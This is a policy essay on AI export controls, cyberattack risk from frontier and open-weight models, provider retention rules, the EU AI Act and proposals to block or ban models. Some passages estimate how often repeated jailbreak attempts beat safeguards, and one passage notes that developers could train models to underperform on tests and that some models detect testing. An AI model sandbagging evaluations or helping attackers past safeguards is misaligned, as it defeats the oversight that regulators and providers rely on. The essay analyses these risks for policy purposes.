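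The danger a model poses in cyberattacks depends on how often attackers can get it to help and how useful that help is. AISI and CAISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, and the best American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, completed it in 6 or 7. If K3 never refuses, it gives an attacker a 10% chance of success. An American model gives a 65% chance multiplied by the chance that the attacker gets past its safeguards, so the attacker is equally likely to succeed with either model when the chance of getting past the safeguards is about 15%.

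| Share of attackers who get past the American safeguards | r for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 |
| 15% | 1 |
| 8% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 15 |

So K3 is the more dangerous of the two only if American safeguards stop more than about 85% of attackers. They probably stop a one-off attempt, since CAISI's 2025 figure was 8% even with a jailbreak. But if attackers tried ten times, with an independent 8% chance each time, at least one attempt would succeed 57% of the time, and r would fall to about 0.3. Providers prevent this by noticing repeated attempts and closing accounts, so the American advantage depends on monitoring at least as much as on refusals.

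These figures are rough because ten attempts at one simulated network with no defenders can't give a precise success rate. GLM-5.3 has since changed the comparison. It completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular has seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If an open model succeeded half as often as the best American models, it would be the more dangerous choice once American safeguards stopped more than half of attackers.

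The value of r differs across these uses, so bystanders and restricted users need separate values instead of the earlier single threshold of 1.75. Bystanders who move as a precaution are mostly firms doing office work and coding, for which 1.1 is a reasonable guess. With the other numbers in that example unchanged, the order then does net harm only if the restricted users who go abroad use providers more than 2.4 times as risky. That seems unlikely for most of them but quite possible for the attackers among them.

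Attackers already had reasons to prefer open models before 12 June, since these models refuse few requests and nobody monitors their use. A criminal whose requests Fable 5 kept refusing could have downloaded a Chinese model in May, so the order can't have pushed many criminals abroad. It mostly pushed people whose requests no safeguard would have blocked.

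## How safety standards reach other countries and which rules preserve that reach

If the June order mostly drove away people whose requests no safeguard would have blocked, it did little direct harm to safety. The longer-term risk is that American safety practices stop reaching other countries. Safety practices spread abroad when a provider applies its own rules to every customer, when a government requires foreign companies to obey its law in order to sell there, and when governments agree on common tests. A provider's rules cover fewer people each time a customer leaves, but laws and shared tests keep more of their reach.

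### Rules that come with the product

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping every request and answer for at least 30 days. The rule overrode contracts that promised customers zero retention and applied even on other companies' cloud platforms, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A bank in Frankfurt that wanted Fable 5 had to accept the rule, though German officials had no part in the decision. To keep the old terms, the bank had to stay on an older Claude model.

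Anthropic wanted the data because an attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks harmful. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company can catch this only by storing requests long enough to compare them. Some of the misuse also comes through accounts stolen from business customers.

Many customers in regulated industries struggled with the rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic was backing away from it by 2 September, after OpenAI adopted zero retention. Under the replacement, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, a company can keep the data in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan the data, but they send their warnings to the customer, and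 no Anthropic employee has to look at the data. In November, 30 days was still the default retention period for every Fable and Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, though eligible companies could have zero retention until the new system was ready.

The new arrangement should work well against a thief who has a bank's password, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It would work badly if the customer itself were misusing the model. But Anthropic offers it to organisations with privacy or regulatory obligations, which are unlikely to be criminal, and Anthropic's real-time filters still cover everyone.

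Customers can therefore get a provider to weaken its rules without leaving, as long as the provider believes they might leave. Giving in can even be safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict retention rule stops 90% of serious misuse but drives a third of customers to providers that stop none. The rule then stops only 60% of the misuse among the original customers, less than a looser rule that stops 70% and keeps everyone. This assumes that attackers are spread evenly among customers. If the third who leave are hospitals whose accounts attackers rarely steal, the strict rule still stops nearly 90%.

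An unpredictable government adds to this pressure by giving customers a reason to keep a second supplier ready, which lets them push harder for looser terms. There is no sign that unpredictability mattered here. The customers Anthropic names are mostly American banks and companies, and they objected on privacy grounds.

### Laws that follow the customer

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread without a treaty. The EU's market is too big for most global companies to give up, and its regulators have the staff and legal power to enforce strict rules. Unlike money, consumers can't easily move to escape the rules. If a company finds it cheaper to make one product than two, it follows the EU's rules everywhere. Microsoft, for example, extended the main rights in the EU's 2018 data protection law to its customers worldwide.

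Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They expected some companies to change their products worldwide and some other governments to copy the law. They thought worldwide product changes were most likely among large American companies selling systems that the draft classed as high-risk.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, came later in the drafting. The Act passed in 2024, and these rules took effect in August 2025. The European Commission then held technical talks with providers for a year before it could punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Three weeks after that date, the Commission's AI Office sent its first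 formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of the riskiest models got extra questions.

Some requirements of the EU AI Act benefit users outside Europe more than others do. A developer tests a model once, so a test done to comply with the Act also benefits customers in Brazil. Filters are less likely to reach other countries, because a provider can turn them on in France and leave them off in Brazil. A company can also withhold a model from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of Llama, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation.

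The EU AI Act covers any provider that sells in the EU, so a Munich firm that switches from Claude to DeepSeek's hosted service is still using a provider that must comply. The Act also covers open-weight models, with lighter duties for the less powerful ones.

Making a Chinese developer comply is harder. The 3% fine exceeds €15 million only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and the Commission may struggle to collect even €15 million from a company with no European assets. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). It can recall a hosted service, for example by stopping a European host from offering GLM-5.3, but it couldn't find every copy that people had already downloaded.

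It is also unclear whether the Commission is trying. The first requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and those about copyright and transparency especially targeted companies that had skipped earlier voluntary talks. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the recipients in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek or Zhipu received one.

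The EU is now a second government that could cut off a Munich customer's access to Claude. But its rules are much easier for companies to plan for than Lutnick's letter was. The duties are public, companies had a year to adjust before any penalties, and a provider can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

### Tests that governments share

The British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3 together in July, although neither country regulated its developer, Moonshot. The assessment didn't depend on how many Britons or Americans used the model. Governments can agree on how to measure a danger regardless of which models their citizens use. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, started a network of such institutes in November 2024.

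This cooperation needs trust, and the June order may have reduced it. If CAISI rated Fable 5's safeguards as highly as Anthropic says, a foreign ministry that Washington asks to rely on CAISI's results could reasonably ask whether the Commerce Department relies on them. The damage doesn't seem severe. In November, officials in Brussels were hoping for a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

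China is competing to shape these agreements. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a Chinese standards body has published two versions of a safety framework. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the State Council has also called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

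Chinese models carry their developers' safety choices abroad, just as Claude carries Anthropic's. If DeepSeek follows the policy it published in December and tests each model without filters before releasing the weights, a user in São Paulo benefits even without knowing about the policy. Chinese regulators do less for foreign users because they mostly protect interests at home. For example, China's internet regulator is reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*).

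The effect of switching providers depends on where the customer is. A Brazilian firm that moves from Claude to GLM-5.3 exchanges Anthropic's safeguards for Zhipu's much weaker ones, while a German firm making the same move keeps whatever protection EU law provides. The United States therefore stands to lose the most influence in countries with little AI regulation of their own, where the provider's rules are nearly the only ones that apply.

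### What would have kept customers in June

The US government could protect that influence by making its restrictions easier to plan for. Some changes would have made a large difference in June, while others would have made very little.

A published threshold for hacking ability would mostly have reassured bystanders, such as a company using GPT-5.5 that couldn't tell on 12 June whether its model was next. It would also have forced officials to explain why similar findings from GPT-5.5 didn't count.

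A shared scale for jailbreak severity would also have helped. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic began working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others as part of the settlement, modelling it on the system security teams use to score software flaws. With such a scale, Amazon's finding would have reached Washington with a severity score, and officials who disagreed with the score would have had to say why.

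Officials who believe an attack is coming can't easily give notice, but they can often raise objections before a model goes on sale. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company, because models can be misused or leaked before release. Assessing models before release would also spare customers, who wouldn't yet have built products on them. These assessments wouldn't have been enough on their own in June, because government testers had already spent weeks with Fable 5.

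A 30-day transition period for existing customers would have prevented the June outage, since Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. It would also have given attackers with accounts 30 more days of access. Commerce could have reduced that risk by ordering Anthropic to block all security-related coding requests at first and leave the rest of the model running, a cruder version of the filter that eventually settled the dispute. This would have inconvenienced programmers but hardly affected customers such as a law firm in Toronto.

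An exemption for allies would have helped less than its supporters at the G7 hoped. Anthropic couldn't determine its users' nationality, so an exemption based on nationality would have left Fable 5 offline for ordinary users. The exemption would have had to cover organisations, as Lutnick's list of 26 June did. The 2014 satellite reform, which let exporters ship most of the newly transferred items to 36 listed countries under a standing exemption, is a good precedent for publishing the terms. But countries left out of an exemption for allies can see that they rank lower. India wasn't on the list of 36, and TCS would have gained nothing from a deal among G7 members. Customers in India and Brazil are also more likely than those in Japan to consider a Chinese model.

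If Commerce had needed the agreement of other departments, the State Department could have pointed out that G7 leaders were meeting in three days. Officials would also have had to put their evidence in writing. These requirements might not have changed the result, because the Defense Department was in open conflict with Anthropic and would probably have voted for the order.

An appeal would have helped only if it had been fast. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit had produced no ruling when the controls ended. The 2018 export control act also puts customers at a disadvantage by exempting Commerce's decisions from the main statute that people use to challenge federal agencies in court. Emergency restraining orders are a better model. An American judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under the same rule, Lutnick's order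 would have expired on 26 June unless someone had justified it again, and customers would have known this from the first evening.

The encryption reform of 2000 shows that the government can give companies a clear procedure, in that case one review per product, and still control the most sensitive sales.

Customers can get some protection without waiting for Congress. Spencer Fane advises them to write contracts that require a provider to warn them of a threatened export order, help them migrate to another model, and lower its fees during a government-ordered shutdown. No contract would have kept Fable 5 running, but a customer with a tested migration plan would have resumed work sooner.

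### Who should be able to block a model

Two days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for giving the government the power to block AI models. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which American regulators can ground until they pass safety tests. He would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would assess the model, and the law would protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

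According to Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. European law presumes that models above the same computing threshold pose a systemic risk.

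Critics see self-interest in this proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and Fudan University published an analysis of the commercial interests behind the proposal. The threshold partly answers this criticism, since it spares small competitors and burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals. But a power to block dangerous models would most affect open-weight developers, because users can remove their models' safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't sell open-weight models. The proposal could both improve safety and benefit Anthropic.

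Rozenshtein, a law professor with no company to defend, reached a similar conclusion. He argues that Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington is going to treat frontier models as national security assets that it can switch on and off. He also warns against the narrower fix of controlling only model weights. That would not affect foreign customers but could bar Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, including some of the people needed to fix the flaws.

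Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a bill with a similar power and a right to challenge decisions in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

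| Scheme | Which models it covers | Who tests them | How a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House review framework | Unpublished | The National Security Agency | No procedure made public |
| Anthropic's proposal | Published limits on computing and company size | A qualified third party | Legal protection against arbitrary decisions, in a form Congress would have to write |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | "Most advanced" models, with no public text | Still in dispute | Federal court |
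| EU AI Act | Published limit on computing, plus models that the Commission adds | The AI Office or experts it appoints | EU courts |

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, doubts that better procedure can make export controls on software work. It argues that controls need a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can track a crate of chips by serial number and visit the warehouse, but opening an AI account takes little more than an email address. A user can fake a location with a VPN, and an American can forward the model's answers to anyone.

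R Street is right that Commerce could not have enforced a rule based on nationality. But a provider can shut off a hosted model at its own servers, as Anthropic did when it switched Fable 5 off worldwide in a few hours. Existing bank rules don't apply to AI companies, as R Street notes, but Congress could require providers to check their customers' identity as banks do. However, some customers abroad would rather download Qwen than send a passport to a US provider.

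R Street's case is stronger for open-weight models, which have no such chokepoint. R Street also raises the concern about trust found in most criticism of the order, arguing that Washington should make its rules durable and predictable enough that the world wants to build "on, not around," American AI.

### The case for acting fast

The government's defenders reply that a dangerous ability can't be recalled once it has spread. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, considers this argument harder to dismiss than critics admit. He distinguishes two policies. Officials could restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they can't already get elsewhere, which is roughly the standard that Anthropic defended. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Requiring proof that an ability is new may mean acting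 too late, but the second policy could cover almost every frontier model, since almost all have some ability that an official could call dangerous. Hoefer thinks the choice between these policies matters more than the fate of any one model, and that Washington is making it case by case without saying so.

Officials may also know things that they can't publish. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. If the report was true, a public explanation might have shown the group how it had been caught. That risk is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weak reason not to show it privately to a judge or a second agency.

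Discretion also gives officials leverage. The June order led to a better filter and to promises that the government would get early access to future frontier models, quick warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. A slower process might have secured less, though Anthropic was already cooperating before the order.

The best argument for vague rules, in AI as in encryption, is that companies game clear ones. An AI developer could stay just under a limit on training computation, as Nvidia did with the chip limits when it designed the H20, and use distillation to give its model another model's abilities with much less computing. A limit on measured ability is harder to evade, but test results vary by chance. Suppose the government controls any model that completes a simulated network attack in more than half of its attempts, and a model's true success rate is 40%. In ten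 attempts, the model has about a one in six chance of exceeding the limit by luck. In a hundred attempts, the chance falls to about one in sixty. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, and some models already seem to detect when someone is testing them.

These problems make a threshold a poor trigger for an automatic ban, but it can still trigger testing. A developer that stays just under the threshold then avoids only a test, so it has less to gain. The government can also publish the subjects of the test and keep the questions secret, as exam boards do. In the EU, the Commission can also apply the strictest rules to a model that falls below the computing threshold. This leaves officials some discretion, and most customers can still work out how the rules will affect them.

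A law could also keep emergency powers, provided that each order expires quickly unless another body confirms it. Officials who feared an attack could then act the same day, but they could no longer leave customers uncertain for months.

### Would banning Chinese models close the gap?

Another approach is to restrict access to the foreign models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October. The proposals in Congress are narrower. One bill would stop federal agencies from using the models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defence budget would bar the Defense Department from using models linked to ten named Chinese companies, or other models derived from them.

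The House investigators want to go further by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and by setting up a "bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The Homeland Security Committee compares the models to cheap telecoms equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing, and admits that models would be harder to remove.

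Bans of this kind make sense for a government worried about its own systems. They are strict but fairly predictable, because they name the companies and go through Congress in public. They would still affect people outside government. Thomson Reuters, for example, could lose federal sales of any product that uses its Qwen-based model. Zhou expects that some companies will avoid Chinese models just in case. The June order may have made foreign users of American models similarly cautious.

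A ban on Chinese models would do little about safety arbitrage abroad. American law doesn't apply to a firm in Jakarta that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines, and American criminals would ignore the ban. Congress could stop American data centres from renting out Chinese models, but that could increase the risk, because foreign customers might move to a host with no filters or download the model and run it without any.

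Such a ban would also hurt trust in American hosts. A company in São Paulo that lost Claude in June and then lost DeepSeek on Amazon's servers would learn that American hosts can't guarantee access to any model, wherever it comes from, and would have a reason to build its next product elsewhere. If Congress wanted the ban anyway, a long transition period would prevent some of the damage.

Price is the other obstacle. In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China asks whether American companies must choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If they must, a ban on the Chinese models would leave them paying more without changing the choice foreign buyers face.

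Many in Washington would rather compete by offering good American open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in September. The American start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October.

American open-weight models would do more to build foreign trust than any promise from the Commerce Department, because Washington can't withdraw them. But if someone in Nairobi used Reflection's Beam to write malware, Reflection would be no more able to notice or stop it than Zhipu would be if the person had used GLM-5.3.
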